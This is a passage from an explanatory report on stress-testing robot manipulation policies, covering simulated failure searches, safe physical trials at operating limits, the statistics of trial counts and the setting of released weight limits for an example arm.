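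Sagar and colleagues tested the rankings on 500 pairs of runs, each with one success and one failure. RoboMD ranked the failure as riskier in 76% to 84% of pairs, depending on the task, against 50% for guessing. On 21 variations absent from its training, its accuracy ranged from 61% to 80% across four simulated tasks. On a physical arm, it correctly ranked four objects, including a piece of bread it had not seen before, by how often the policy failed with them. This is a small test, since four objects have only 24 possible orders.

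Sagar and colleagues also used the rankings to choose training data. When they retrained an object-lifting policy on the failures that RoboMD ranked highest, its accuracy rose from 67.9% to 92.8%. Retraining on all known failures took about seven times as much data and raised accuracy to only 85.5%.

RoboMD is a kind of *surrogate model*, a statistical model that uses tests already run to predict the results of others with less effort than running them. While it explores, it counts a condition as a failure if the nearest recorded run failed, so it cannot discover a kind of failure unlike any in the records. It also cannot correct for a factor that people left out. Its accuracy on new variations can be as low as 61%, so it is better suited to deciding which tests to run first than to replacing any of them.

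### Changing the object's shape

Customers' containers also vary in shape, which a few numbers cannot easily describe. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, start with a digital model of an ordinary object and search for small deformations that make a policy fail. ("Red-teaming" means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.)

1. A person or a vision-language model picks points on the surface to move, and others to hold still.
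2. The search draws a set of random displacements for the movable points. A deformation program bends the rest of the surface smoothly to follow them.
3. The policy attempts the task in simulation with each new shape, from many starting positions.
4. The search keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, copies them, moves a random selection of their points a little further, and tests again.

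The final shapes reduced success by 62% to 99% of its original value, depending on the task and on whether people or the vision-language model chose the points. The model's points caused a larger loss than people's for grasping household objects (76% against 63%), but a much smaller one for opening drawers (62% against 99%). When Goel and colleagues limited the average distance the points could move, the losses were still 43% to 61%.

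Here too, much of the drop in success did not require a search. On the household objects, randomly displacing the points that the vision-language model had chosen cut success by 65%, compared with 76% for the full method.

Goel and colleagues then 3D-printed some of the shapes and tested them on physical arms. They ran 40 trials per plug shape and 20 per household object.

| Object | Original shape | Altered shape | Altered shape, after retraining |
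|---|---|---|---|
| Plug, first alteration | 90% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Plug, second alteration | 90% | 55% | 82.5% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% | not tested |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% | not tested |

The simulator had predicted 25% and 45% for the two altered plugs, which is close to the real results given the number of trials. This is stronger evidence than most simulated searches offer, though the team printed only four altered shapes. They warn that the match may not hold for other tasks and objects.

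The retraining results should be read with some caution. Goel and colleagues retrained a separate policy for each altered plug and did not report how it performed on the other, so each policy may have learned one more shape without becoming more tolerant of different shapes in general. They also describe performance on the original plug as preserved, but the success rate of the policy retrained on the first alteration fell from 96% to 87.5% on the original plug in simulation and from 90% to 85% in physical trials. The physical difference is only two trials out of 40, but a team should repeat its nominal tests after any such retraining.

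### Many different failures

A search for the worst case tends to return many versions of the same failure. *Quality diversity* methods search for a varied set of failures instead. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to VLAs with a method called Q-DEG. Q-DEG varies 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera and the lamp, and the colors of the table and its reflections.

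1. CMA-ES proposes eight scenes.
2. A repair step moves objects as little as possible to keep the instruction true. If the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate, the bowl has to stay near the plate.
3. The policy attempts each scene four times. Q-DEG records the failure rate, but sets it to zero if all four attempts fail.
4. Q-DEG reads the activity inside the policy's network at the start of each attempt and reduces it to two numbers, which assign the scene to one cell of a 100 × 100 grid. Scenes that the network represents similarly share a cell.
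5. A scene earns a high score if it causes more failures than its cell usually does, or if few hard scenes have landed in that cell before. CMA-ES uses these scores for its next proposals.
6. When no new scene improves on the old ones, the search restarts from the hardest scene in one of the filled cells.

Scenes where every attempt fails get no credit because they may be impossible, and because Zhao and colleagues want successful attempts to use for retraining. This makes sense for improving a policy, but it can hide serious weaknesses from a safety tester. If the policy fails 95% of the time in a scene, all four attempts will fail about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), and Q-DEG will then treat the scene the same as one with no failures. A tester should set aside scenes where every attempt fails and check them.

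Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with small random changes to the ordinary scenes and with a CMA-ES search for failures alone, giving each method 3,200 attempts per policy. All three found hundreds of scenes that were hard but possible. The CMA-ES search found about as many as Q-DEG for two policies, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. For π0.5, the most robust policy, Q-DEG found the most scenes, probably because its more varied scenes gave it more places to search from.

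They then retrained each policy on its own successful attempts in the hard scenes. The table shows success rates before and after retraining with Q-DEG, in the ordinary scenes and in hard scenes not used in training.

| Policy | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Q-DEG's hard scenes, before | Q-DEG's hard scenes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 89.6% | 54.8% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 93.8% | 47.2% | 69.1% |
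| π0.5 | 98.4% | 95.6% | 38.0% | 81.8% |

π0.5 improved by nearly 44 points in the hard scenes, while π0-FAST improved by just over one and lost seven in the ordinary scenes. Across the ordinary scenes and the hard scenes from all three methods, Q-DEG gave every policy its best average. But for π0.5 its lead over the plain CMA-ES search was small, at 80.9% against 79.1%. In the hard scenes that the plain search had found, retraining with Q-DEG raised π0.5 only from 55% to 58%, while retraining on its successful attempts in other scenes from the plain search raised it to 69%. Variety in the training scenes therefore helped overall but did not cover every weakness.

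Zhao and colleagues also report that a policy retrained this way in simulation guided a physical arm to the right bowl more consistently. A trial counted as a success once the gripper was around the bowl's rim, so the trials did not test whether the arm could lift the bowl without dropping it.

### The boundary itself

An engineer writing a limit into a manual needs to know where reliable operation ends, which a collection of failures doesn't directly show. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) samples both successes and failures and fits a curve between them. The robot must pick up an object and place it within 3 cm of a target, using a scripted controller instead of a learned policy. For the Franka Panda, an arm with a two-finger gripper, eight factors vary: friction, mass, size, shape, off-centre weight, joint-position error, obstacles and placement.

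The first stage spreads 20,000 runs over the conditions, 10,000 for the Franka and 10,000 for the UR5e, an arm with a suction gripper. It uses Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each factor's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses every slice once. The second stage applies only to the Franka:

1. Divide the range of each continuous factor into ten bins and calculate the success rate in each.
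2. Keep the range of bins where success was between 30% and 70%.
3. Run another 10,000 tests within these ranges, with 30% of them devoted to slippery objects of 0.5 kg or more.
4. Fit a model that predicts the chance of success from friction μ and mass m.

All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one workstation. A single trial on a physical robot can take minutes, so testers need to choose conditions with methods that require fewer trials, such as Gaussian processes.

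The fitted model for the Franka is

log(P / (1 − P)) = −1.469 + 3.691μ − 0.419m − 1.400μm

where P is the chance of success and m is in kilograms. At a 50% chance, the left side is zero, which gives the failure boundary:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

| Mass | Friction needed for 50% success |
|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 0.43 |
| 0.5 kg | 0.56 |
| 1.0 kg | 0.82 |
| 1.4 kg | 1.19 |

The tests covered friction coefficients up to 1.2, so no tested friction reaches 50% success with objects heavier than about 1.4 kg. Kim's text gives 0.62 as the friction coefficient for 50% success with a 1 kg object, but the equation predicts only about 39% success at that friction. Anyone who wants to use the result should calculate it from the equation.

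The curve also reflects failures other than slipping, because the runs varied joint errors, obstacles and the other factors too. These failures push the whole curve up. By the grip formula, a 100 g object should need almost no friction, but the fitted boundary is at 0.43. The curve therefore describes an average over Kim's mix of conditions and would shift if the mix changed.

The friction at which about half the attempts succeed overall is a poor operating limit. Kim suggests using the Franka only above that value, 0.49, but RoboGate passes a policy only if its success rate is at least 92%. By the fitted equation, the success rate with a 100 g object reaches 92% at a friction of 1.11, and with objects above about 250 g it doesn't reach 92% at any tested friction.

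RoboGate also records how each run failed. Of the Franka's failures, 38% were timeouts, 27% were dropped objects, 20% were collisions and 15% were missed grasps. Nearly half were therefore drops or collisions, which could hurt somebody. Higher friction reduces failures overall, but the remaining ones are more likely to be collisions. Timeouts were the most common failure over most of the range below a friction of about 0.77, and collisions were the most common above it.

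Kim repeated the 10,000 spread runs on two more arms, with the work area centred about half a metre from the base.

| Robot | Gripper | Reach | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR3e | Suction | 0.50 m | 9.6% |
| UR5e | Suction | 0.85 m | 74.3% |
| UR10e | Suction | 1.30 m | 61.6% |
| Franka Panda | Two fingers | 0.855 m | 33.3% |

The UR3e could barely reach the work area, which probably explains most of its failures. The UR10e has more than enough reach but did worse than the UR5e. Kim first attributes this to a wider range of placements, then to awkward joint angles because the objects are too close to the base, and later to imprecision at longer distances. These explanations conflict, and moving the table while keeping the same arm would help to distinguish them. The Franka's result provides little evidence about reach, because the Franka had a different gripper and its tests included friction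 and shape, while the UR5e's did not.

The second stage may not have helped much. Only 31.1% of its runs fell in conditions with 30% to 70% success, while Kim expected about 40% from sampling the narrowed ranges evenly. Looking at one factor at a time may explain the shortfall. A mass bin can average 50% success because the arm nearly always lifts the high-friction objects in it and nearly always drops the slippery ones, leaving few uncertain cases.

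Kim measures the benefit by how well a broader risk model ranks failures above successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The extra runs raised the score from 0.754 to 0.780. However, Kim reports the same 0.754 for 20,000 evenly spread runs as for the first stage alone, and gives only an estimate for sampling entirely near the boundary. The comparison therefore doesn't show that focusing on the boundary works better than doing more runs.

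Kim, the sole author, works at the company that makes RoboGate. All the results come from simulation, and a 500-run trial on a real Franka is still only planned, so the location of the physical boundary is unknown. Other researchers have designed studies to compare simulated and real failures.

Kim also used RoboGate to test seven VLAs, counting two versions of Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 separately, on 68 pick-and-place scenes in the simulator Isaac Sim. All seven failed every scene, while the scripted controller completed them all. One version of GR00T had succeeded in 97.65% of LIBERO tasks, which run in a different simulator, MuJoCo. Kim concludes that high scores on an academic test suite do not show that a robot is ready for industrial use.

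That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing simulators. Kim claims to have kept the surroundings and camera fixed, but later lists different objects, table layouts and camera positions among the likely causes. The software that converts a VLA's outputs into joint movements could also be a cause. Kim suspects a scaling error in this conversion for SmolVLA, a small model that collided in 66 of the 68 scenes. The scripted controller's success doesn't rule out a conversion error in the other models, because the controller has no network outputs to convert.

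These results also can't be used to locate the models' limits, because the models failed even with ordinary objects in ordinary light. They are another reason for testers to report success and safety separately. The retrained GR00T missed every object but had no collisions, and RoboGate gave it 49 points out of 100.

### Which failure each search would report

Suppose that only three conditions make the example arm fail. The figures are invented.

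| Condition | Share of picks | Failure rate | Result | Failures per million picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damp 1.6 kg tub | 2% | 60% | The tub slips back onto the table from a height of 2 cm. | 12,000 |
| Worker's hand behind the tub | 0.1% | 5% | The arm presses the hand with 300 N. | 50 |
| Tub upside down under a spotlight | 0.0001% | 100% | The gripper closes on air. | 1 |

Adaptive stress testing would probably find the damp tub, which fails most often but does little harm. Falsification with the 140 N rule would find the trapped hand, but only if somebody had written the rule and put a hand in the simulation. A search for the highest failure rate would find the upside-down tub, although it almost never occurs and endangers nobody. Q-DEG might find both the damp tub and the hand, but it would discard the upside-down tub because it always fails. A boundary search would find the mass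 at which damp tubs start to slip, and would find the hand only if the hand's position were one of the factors.

The trapped hand matters most for a safety decision, but only one of the five methods is likely to put it first. A team can improve the other four by changing what counts as a failure. If adaptive stress testing counts only contacts above 140 N, it will search for the most likely way the robot could hurt somebody. Liu and colleagues could also have scored runs by dropped objects or excessive force instead of task failure, because their search needs only a number from each run.

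None of these searches measures how often a robot will fail in use. UniVLA's 88% failure rate, for example, applies to conditions chosen to make it fail. To estimate the failure rate at a customer's site, a team has to know how common each condition is there, or test the conditions in the same proportions as they occur there.

Zhao and colleagues also tried drawing conditions evenly from the full range of every factor. In 3,200 attempts, this found no scenes that were hard but possible for π0-FAST, because the policy failed almost everywhere. Q-DEG found hundreds in the same number of attempts. With a robust policy, thousands of runs may all succeed even though failures exist, because the failures occupy a narrow region that the search never samples.

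## Trials at the limits on real robots

Physical trials are slow and risky, so teams run hundreds of them instead of the tens of thousands they would run in a simulator, and they have to set up each trial so that a failure does no harm.

### Making failure harmless

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) recommends starting in simulation and then using controlled fixtures, harmless substitutes for dangerous objects, a written stopping procedure and an emergency stop that works independently of the robot. For the example arm, that could mean sealed tubs of sand instead of hot soup, a foam mat under the arm's path, and an operator behind a screen with a stop button that cuts the motor power directly.

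Researchers can test robots on dummies instead of people. In *Physical Twins*, Peiros, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an artificial arm whose shoulder rotates in its socket and also slides as a real shoulder blade does. Its joint limits are adjustable, and a Franka robot arm sensed them while moving the artificial arm. A study with human participants would need ethics board approval and volunteers, who would each move differently.

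A dummy also lets testers deliberately exceed the limit. At NIST, Dagalakis, Yoo and Oeste made disposable pieces of artificial abdomen with internal markers that show how far the tissue deformed (*Human-Robot Collaboration Dynamic Impact Testing and Calibration Instrument for Disposable Robot Safety*, 2016). They struck these pieces with forces and pressures below, at and above the levels in a proposed ISO standard. Such measurements are still proxies for harm, and *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* warns against presenting force or displacement as direct evidence about injury.

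Running the robot slowly also reduces the danger, since an arm at a quarter of its normal speed has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy. But speed affects whether the arm fails. With a friction coefficient of 0.22 and a 40 N grip, the example arm can hold 1.49 kg when it accelerates upward at 2 m/s², and 1.71 kg at 0.5 m/s². A team that tested only in slow motion would set the weight limit about 15% too high. Slow runs are useful for catching gross faults, such as an arm that moves toward the wrong side of the table, but the team then has to repeat the trials at full speed.

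The team approaches the limit in small steps, such as adding 100 g at a time to a damp tub, starting from 800 g. Before starting, the team must write a rule for when to end the series, for example after any contact with the dummy hand above 140 N, any tub that lands off the mat, or three drops at the same mass. The rule is written in advance because people who have spent a morning setting up are tempted to try one more step. If the operator presses the stop button just before the gripper reaches the dummy, the team should record a rescue and not credit the robot with avoiding the collision.

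Some robots break before testers can record a useful number of failures. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), researchers made humanoids fall by cutting the power, pushing them, making the ground slippery and putting obstacles in their way. A robot with protective padding went through more than thirty falls, while unprotected robots typically broke within the first three. The padding made repeated trials possible, but the results apply to a padded robot, and a bare one would land harder on whatever was beneath it.

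### Keeping everything else the same

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested a policy that folds shirts with two arms. It succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, they ran it eight more times from the same arrangements, and it failed every time. If the true success rate were still 65%, only about one in 4,400 sets of eight runs would all fail, so something in the room must have affected the policy. If a team had started testing heavier shirts that week, it would have mistakenly attributed the failures to the weight.

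They caught the change because they had matched the starting arrangements by laying a stored image over the live camera view and moving objects until the two agreed. A boundary test needs the same care, and a few trials under nominal conditions at the start and end of every session. If the nominal results shift, the rest of that session's data are suspect. *Intercepting the Future* (2026), which measured how a robot coped with increasingly fast objects, ran each method's whole speed sweep in one session for this reason.

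If the mass always rises in small steps, its effect gets mixed with the effect of time, because damp tubs dry out over an afternoon, gripper pads wear and motors warm up. One solution is to raise the mass carefully once to find where the trials become dangerous, then repeat the masses below that point in random order, wetting the tubs again before each pick.

Resetting the scene also keeps the trials independent. In the simulated factory of *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), nobody resets anything between jobs, so each job starts in the state the previous one left. Treating the jobs as independent observations would understate the uncertainty. The example arm has the same problem if it nudges the next tub each time it misses one. The team may learn little more from a hundred picks in five unbroken runs than from five independent observations.

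Scoring needs rules too. Three members of Kress-Gazit's team watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called it a failure and one a success. The team recommends that the person who designed the behaviour write the criteria and that somebody else apply them without knowing which policy is running. They also recommend a checklist with a line for collisions. In their pancake-flipping trials, the policy with the worst success rate (4 of 23) never collided, while one that succeeded in 11 of 17 runs collided in two.

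### What developers report

Companies do much of this testing but publish little of it. Sharon Aluma, a product manager at Boston Dynamics, describes on the company's blog how its engineers test Stretch, a mobile robot that unloads boxes from trailers and shipping containers. Their laboratory has replicas of customers' loading docks, conveyors and containers. They test the robot on boxes of up to 50 pounds (about 23 kg), including some with busy printed designs. They either recreate boxes to a customer's specifications or use products the customer has shipped to them. In separate test cells, engineers run robots through the same box-handling movements for long periods to find out what wears out or breaks.

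Using the customer's own freight is a good way to catch factors nobody listed. But this is a company's account of its own product, and Aluma gives no trial counts or failure rates. Aluma also doesn't say what happens above 50 pounds or under which conditions Stretch drops a box.

### The Minnesota trials

A University of Minnesota study from July 2026 is much more open. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, ran 2,331 trials on a physical UR5e arm, controlled by π0 after further training on 120 to 160 demonstrations per task. The arm had to pick up a blue block, set a cup upright, or take the lid off a pot and put a green block inside. They varied three factors:

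- the object's position, on an 11 × 11 grid
- the table's height, at 1, 2 or 3 inches above a reference level
- the position of the outside camera, behind the scene, to the right of it, or in between

The arm could reach only 86 to 93 of the 121 positions, depending on the height. That left 804 combinations for each of the first two tasks and 723 for the third, where the block, lid and pot also had to fit without overlapping. The team tried them all, which comes to about 39 hours at roughly a minute per trial.

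They scored the robot's progress on each task rather than only whether it succeeded. Scores ran from 0 to 2 for the block task, 0 to 3 for the cup task and 0 to 6 for the pot task, in half-point steps for moving close to the object, touching it, grasping it and so on.

Few teams can spare 39 hours for every version of a policy, so the study asked how well a tester could predict the whole map of scores from 100 trials. For this, Liao and colleagues used surrogate models, the best known of which is the *Gaussian process*. It assumes that similar conditions produce similar scores, and measures the similarity of two conditions x and x′ as

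k(x, x′) = σ² × exp(−Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²)

Here σ² describes how much scores vary overall, and ℓᵢ is a length scale for factor i. A short length scale means that scores change quickly as that factor changes. The program chooses the length scales that best explain the scores so far. It then predicts a score for any untested condition, together with an uncertainty:

prediction = kᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ y

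uncertainty² = σ² − kᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ k

In these formulas, y is the list of measured scores, K holds the similarities between the tested conditions, k holds the similarities between those and the new condition, I is the identity matrix and σₙ² is the noise variance. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measured scores, in which scores from conditions similar to the new one generally count most.

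Suppose the example team is mapping damp tubs between 1 and 2 kg, has tested only the two ends, and uses a length scale of 0.5 kg. Ignoring noise, the uncertainty at 1.1 kg is 28% of what it was before any trials, because the test at 1 kg was close by. At 1.5 kg it is still 86%. The simplest rule is to run the next trial where the uncertainty is greatest, here at 1.5 kg.

The full procedure is:

1. Run 30 trials at randomly chosen conditions.
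2. Fit the surrogate model to all the results so far.
3. Calculate how informative a trial at each untested condition would be.
4. Run the most informative one, add its score and return to step 2, until the budget of 100 trials runs out.

Liao and colleagues tried several surrogates and several rules for step 3. The best combination replaced the Gaussian process with four small neural networks and chose conditions where each network was fairly confident but the networks disagreed with one another.

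### What the method saved

With trials chosen this way, the surrogate typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100 to match the best accuracy that a surrogate fitted to random trials reached in predicting the full map. On a measure that also takes into account how realistic the uncertainty estimate is, it needed 50 to 65 fewer. Results also varied less between attempts, which matters to a team that will run its evaluation only once.

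These savings come from a replay. The team already had all 2,331 results, so the program "ran" a trial by looking up its score. This let the team check the program against the true map, but it left out the work of setting up each new condition. An operator following the program may have to change the table height after almost every pick, whereas one working through a list can finish all the trials at one height first. At a minute per trial, skipping 20 to 40 trials saves only 20 to 40 minutes, and a few dozen table changes could take that long. The method would help more where each trial takes ten minutes or damages something.

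The program also doesn't search for a boundary. The scores affect its uncertainty formula only through the fitted settings, so with those settings fixed, it would pick 1.5 kg next whether the arm had dropped the 2 kg tub or delivered it. This suits a team that wants to map the whole range, but a team that wants to find where the drop rate reaches 1% would do better to choose conditions where the predicted rate is close to 1% and still uncertain.

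### Which factors mattered

The demonstrations had covered only some values of each factor, so the team could compare familiar values with new ones.

| Factor | In the demonstrations | New in the trials | Distance | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object position | Two opposite quarters of the table | The other two quarters | about 6 inches | largest |
| Camera | Behind, right | In between | about 2.5 feet | slightly smaller |
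| Table height | 1 and 3 inches | 2 inches | 1 inch | smallest |

As in the simulated sweeps, the ranking depends on how far the testers moved each factor, which Liao and colleagues point out. The table-height test was the easiest of the three because the new height lay between the familiar ones and was only an inch from them. The result doesn't show how the robot would perform with a table at 5 inches.

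Height also mattered more than the ranking suggests. The policy did much worse at 1 inch than at 3, although it had seen equally many demonstrations at both. For the part of the pot task that the team later used for retraining, the average scores out of 6 were:

| | Table at 1 inch | Table at 3 inches |
|---|---|---|
| Camera behind | 3.43 | 4.06 |
| Camera to the right | 1.00 | 3.83 |

Lowering the table reduced performance by 0.6 points with the rear camera position and by 2.8 with the other, so a tester who varied the height with only the rear camera would have missed most of the problem. Liao and colleagues report that the losses from new values of several factors roughly add up, but the effects in these four averages, all at familiar values, clearly don't.

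The study covers a range of conditions that people set in advance. It included no trials at 0 or 4 inches, and the light and the objects' orientation stayed the same. Scores were worst at the lowest height, so a team looking for the arm's limits would want to test lower still. The program can only choose conditions from its list, so a person has to notice that the worst scores are at the edge of the range and extend it.

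There are two further reasons not to treat the map as a guide to safety. The team ran each condition only once because repeated runs had looked consistent, but one run isn't enough to distinguish a condition that never fails from one that fails 20% of the time. The scores also measure progress, so a cup that the arm drops onto its base earns 2.5 points out of 3. A collision could trigger the emergency stop and end the trial, but the scale doesn't deduct points for collisions.

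### How many trials a claim needs

If the example arm lifts 20 damp tubs and drops none, its true drop rate could easily still be 10%. For an arm that drops a fraction p of its tubs, the probability of n picks without a drop is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit on the drop rate at 95% confidence after n picks without a drop.

| Trials without a failure | True failure rate could still be |
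|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A useful approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. The first row shows why three falls of an unprotected humanoid would provide little evidence even if all three went well.

When some trials fail, testers need a range around the measured rate. A common choice is the Wilson interval, which *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) uses for its robot trials. For a measured rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

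(p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) ± z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

Testers can compare two counts directly with Fisher's exact test, as *SHAPE* (2026) does. The test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if both conditions had the same true rate. The table compares several results against 13 successes out of 20.

| Successes | 95% interval | Probability of such a difference from 13 of 20 by chance |
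|---|---|---|
| 13 of 20 | 43% to 82% | – |
| 10 of 20 | 30% to 70% | 52% |
| 5 of 20 | 11% to 47% | 2.5% |
| 2 of 20 | 3% to 30% | 0.08% |

A policy that succeeds in 13 of 20 trials in dry conditions and 2 of 20 in damp ones almost certainly performs worse in the damp. If it succeeds in 13 and 10, the results don't show whether it does. The row for 5 of 20 shows that two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is probably real, so checking for overlap is only a rough test.

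*Physical AI* (2026) warns against concluding that two conditions are equally good because a test found no clear difference between them. If the true success rates were 65% and 50%, a team would need about 170 trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A maker who ran 20 trials in each and reported that dampness "made no significant difference" would mislead the customer, even though the statement was true.

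Common practice falls well short of these numbers. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of work on robot hands, found that ten trials per result was the most common count. *HABIT* (2026) ran 20 per condition and described a formal estimate of the variance as impractical because of the cost of further runs, but an uncertainty interval can be calculated from the 20 already done. Selection can also distort the figures. *SuperSuit* (2026) tested three saved versions of each policy 20 times, reported the best one, and acknowledges that this raises the success rates.

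*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* proposes minimum counts for physical trials:

- 100 trials to report a success rate to within about 10 percentage points
- 40 trials per factor to rank factors by how much they matter
- 101 trials per factor, and another 101 under nominal conditions, to claim that a particular factor does harm
- 57 matched pairs to detect a 20-point difference between two policies, where each pair starts from the same arrangement

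Matching helps because only the pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails provide evidence about which is better. The figure of 57 is based on a guess that this happens in 30% of pairs. The survey also estimates that comparing two policies on three tasks, including trials with unfamiliar objects, would take 942 trials, or about 16 hours not counting repairs, but nobody has yet run the full protocol.

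Repeating trials with the same few objects doesn't help support claims about objects in general. Three hundred clean picks of one tub show only that the arm can lift that tub. According to the survey, a claim about unfamiliar objects that is accurate to within 10 points requires testing 93 different objects. For the example arm, 15 picks of each of 20 kinds of tub would be far more informative than 300 picks of one.

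Fisher's exact test can also compare how often policies fail in a particular way. In one of Kress-Gazit's comparisons, two policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. Six of the first policy's seven failures were missed grasps or early drops. In all six of its failures, the second policy picked the bar up but took it to the wrong place. If both policies were equally prone to missed grasps and early drops, a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time. The team sorted the failures into types after seeing them, so the result is tentative until new trials confirm it.

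### Stopping early

Many teams would like to run 20 trials, look at the result, and add ten more if it is unclear. This invalidates an ordinary statistical test, even when done in good faith, because each look is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed a test called STEP that lets the tester check the results after every trial. The tester first sets the largest number of trials and the acceptable chance of a false alarm, for example 50 trials and 5%. STEP spreads that 5% evenly over the 50 checks, so each adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a false alarm. Before the trials begin, a program works out which pairs of success counts are lopsided enough to stop at each stage, so the tester only has to look up the answer.

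One of their trials was, in effect, a boundary test. A robot cleaned up a spill with a familiar towel and mug, and then with a differently patterned towel and a taller mug. Over 50 runs each, the success rates were 28% and 80%. STEP would have detected the gap after 8 to 13 runs per condition, depending on the maximum number of runs set beforehand. In a task where the robot put a carrot on a plate, the comparison between success rates of 59% and 68% was still undecided after 100 runs each. Confirming a ten-point drop at the edge of an operating envelope therefore takes many more runs than confirming a large one.

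Graded scores can speed this up. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running total of evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of trials they multiply it by

1 + ξ × (r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the two scores, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a setting between 0 and 1 that the program adjusts using earlier trials. They stop when the total reaches 20, which keeps the chance of a false alarm below 1 in 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5 and plain success or failure, eight clear wins in a row are enough (1.5⁸ ≈ 26).

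They applied this to results from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), for which a group at Toyota Research Institute ran blind trials in random order. Five comparisons on physical robots had taken 500 runs. STEP would have needed 376, and graded scores cut this to 286. The comparison on cutting an apple was still undecided after 50 runs per policy when only success counted, but partial credit settled it in 29.

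Partial credit for progress is the wrong score for safety, as the dropped cup shows. But the method accepts any measure with a fixed range, so a tester could use the peak force on a dummy hand, scaled from 0 to 1. The guarantee also depends on independent trials, and trials are not independent if damp tubs slowly dry from one to the next.

### From a measured boundary to a released limit

Suppose the maker of the example arm wants to state a maximum weight for damp tubs at which the arm drops no more than 1% of them. In the invented figures, the true drop rate is 1% at 1 kg. At that weight, the arm has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 picks without a drop. Even with a true drop rate of 0.1%, it would pass only about 74% of the time. The team therefore has to test at a lower weight. Suppose the arm passes at 800 g.

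That result allows for luck in the trials but not for differences between the trials and ordinary use, and more picks in the same laboratory wouldn't change that. The safety margin covers those differences. If worn gripper pads reduce friction by 10%, then by the grip formula the arm can hold 10% less weight. If customers' scales read up to 5% low, the limit has to fall again, to 800 g × 0.9 / 1.05, or about 690 g. The maker might round this down and release the arm for damp tubs of up to 650 g. If the trials had used worn pads, the margin wouldn't have needed a separate allowance for wear.

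The 650 g figure falls well short of the 2 kg the maker had promised. Lifting at 0.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² raises the weight the fingers can hold by only about 15%. Squeezing with 60 N instead of 40 N raises it by half, but dents thin tubs. Fencing off the floor under the arm's path does not change the drop rate, but it keeps people's feet out of the way, so most drops become task failures instead of safety failures.

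The maker also needs a way to enforce each limit. The arm could lift each tub a centimetre, weigh it with a sensor in the wrist and put it back if it is too heavy. But the sensor can't tell a damp tub from a dry one, so the maker would have to apply the 650 g limit to every tub or add a check for moisture. A light meter could stop the arm when the light falls below the darkest level at which it passed, and a speed limiter could hold it to the speed used in the trials. A line in the manual is cheaper than any of these but works only if operators read and follow it.

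Limits can also be too strict. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that overcautious rules on speed and distance can rule out useful physical interaction. It adds that acceptable limits depend on the person, and that a robot working near a premature baby's head would need evidence specific to that case. A contact limit from tests with an adult dummy doesn't apply to a baby.

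### Testing again after every update

A released limit applies to only one version of the policy. Liao and colleagues retrained their policy on extra demonstrations at conditions where it had failed. The average score rose by 0.6 points out of 3 in the cup task and 1.3 out of 6 in the pot task, but scores fell at a few conditions. Goel and colleagues' retrained plug policies also did slightly worse on the original plug. An update that improves the average can therefore make the arm worse at the condition that determines its limit.

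After each update, the team should at least repeat the nominal trials and the 299 picks at 800 g, which take about five hours at a minute each. The team will usually detect a bad update much sooner. If the new policy drops 5% of the tubs, the first drop comes after 20 picks on average, and the team can stop testing then.

The team can't restart the count after a drop and keep going until it gets 299 clean picks. An arm with a true drop rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, so ten attempts would give it a 40% chance of release. If the team wants to allow for one unlucky drop, it has to say so beforehand, and the arm then needs to complete 473 picks with no more than one drop.

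## How well images, video models and simulators predict failures on the real robot

Few teams can run hundreds of physical trials in every condition after every update, so they want to predict where the robot will fail without running it. Several research groups have made such predictions and then checked them on hardware.

A prediction can be wrong in two ways. It is a *false alarm* if a simulator shows the example arm dropping tubs at 200 lux but the real arm holds them. The team then spends a morning on unnecessary trials, or the maker promises less than the arm can do. It is a *missed failure* if the simulator shows no drops at 200 lux but the real arm does drop tubs. Missed failures matter more for safety. A team will usually check a predicted failure with a physical trial, but it has little reason to test a condition that looked safe, so the problem may go unnoticed until a tub falls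 on a worker's foot. Most studies report how closely predicted and real success rates agree overall, which doesn't show how many failures the prediction missed.

### Predicting from edited photographs

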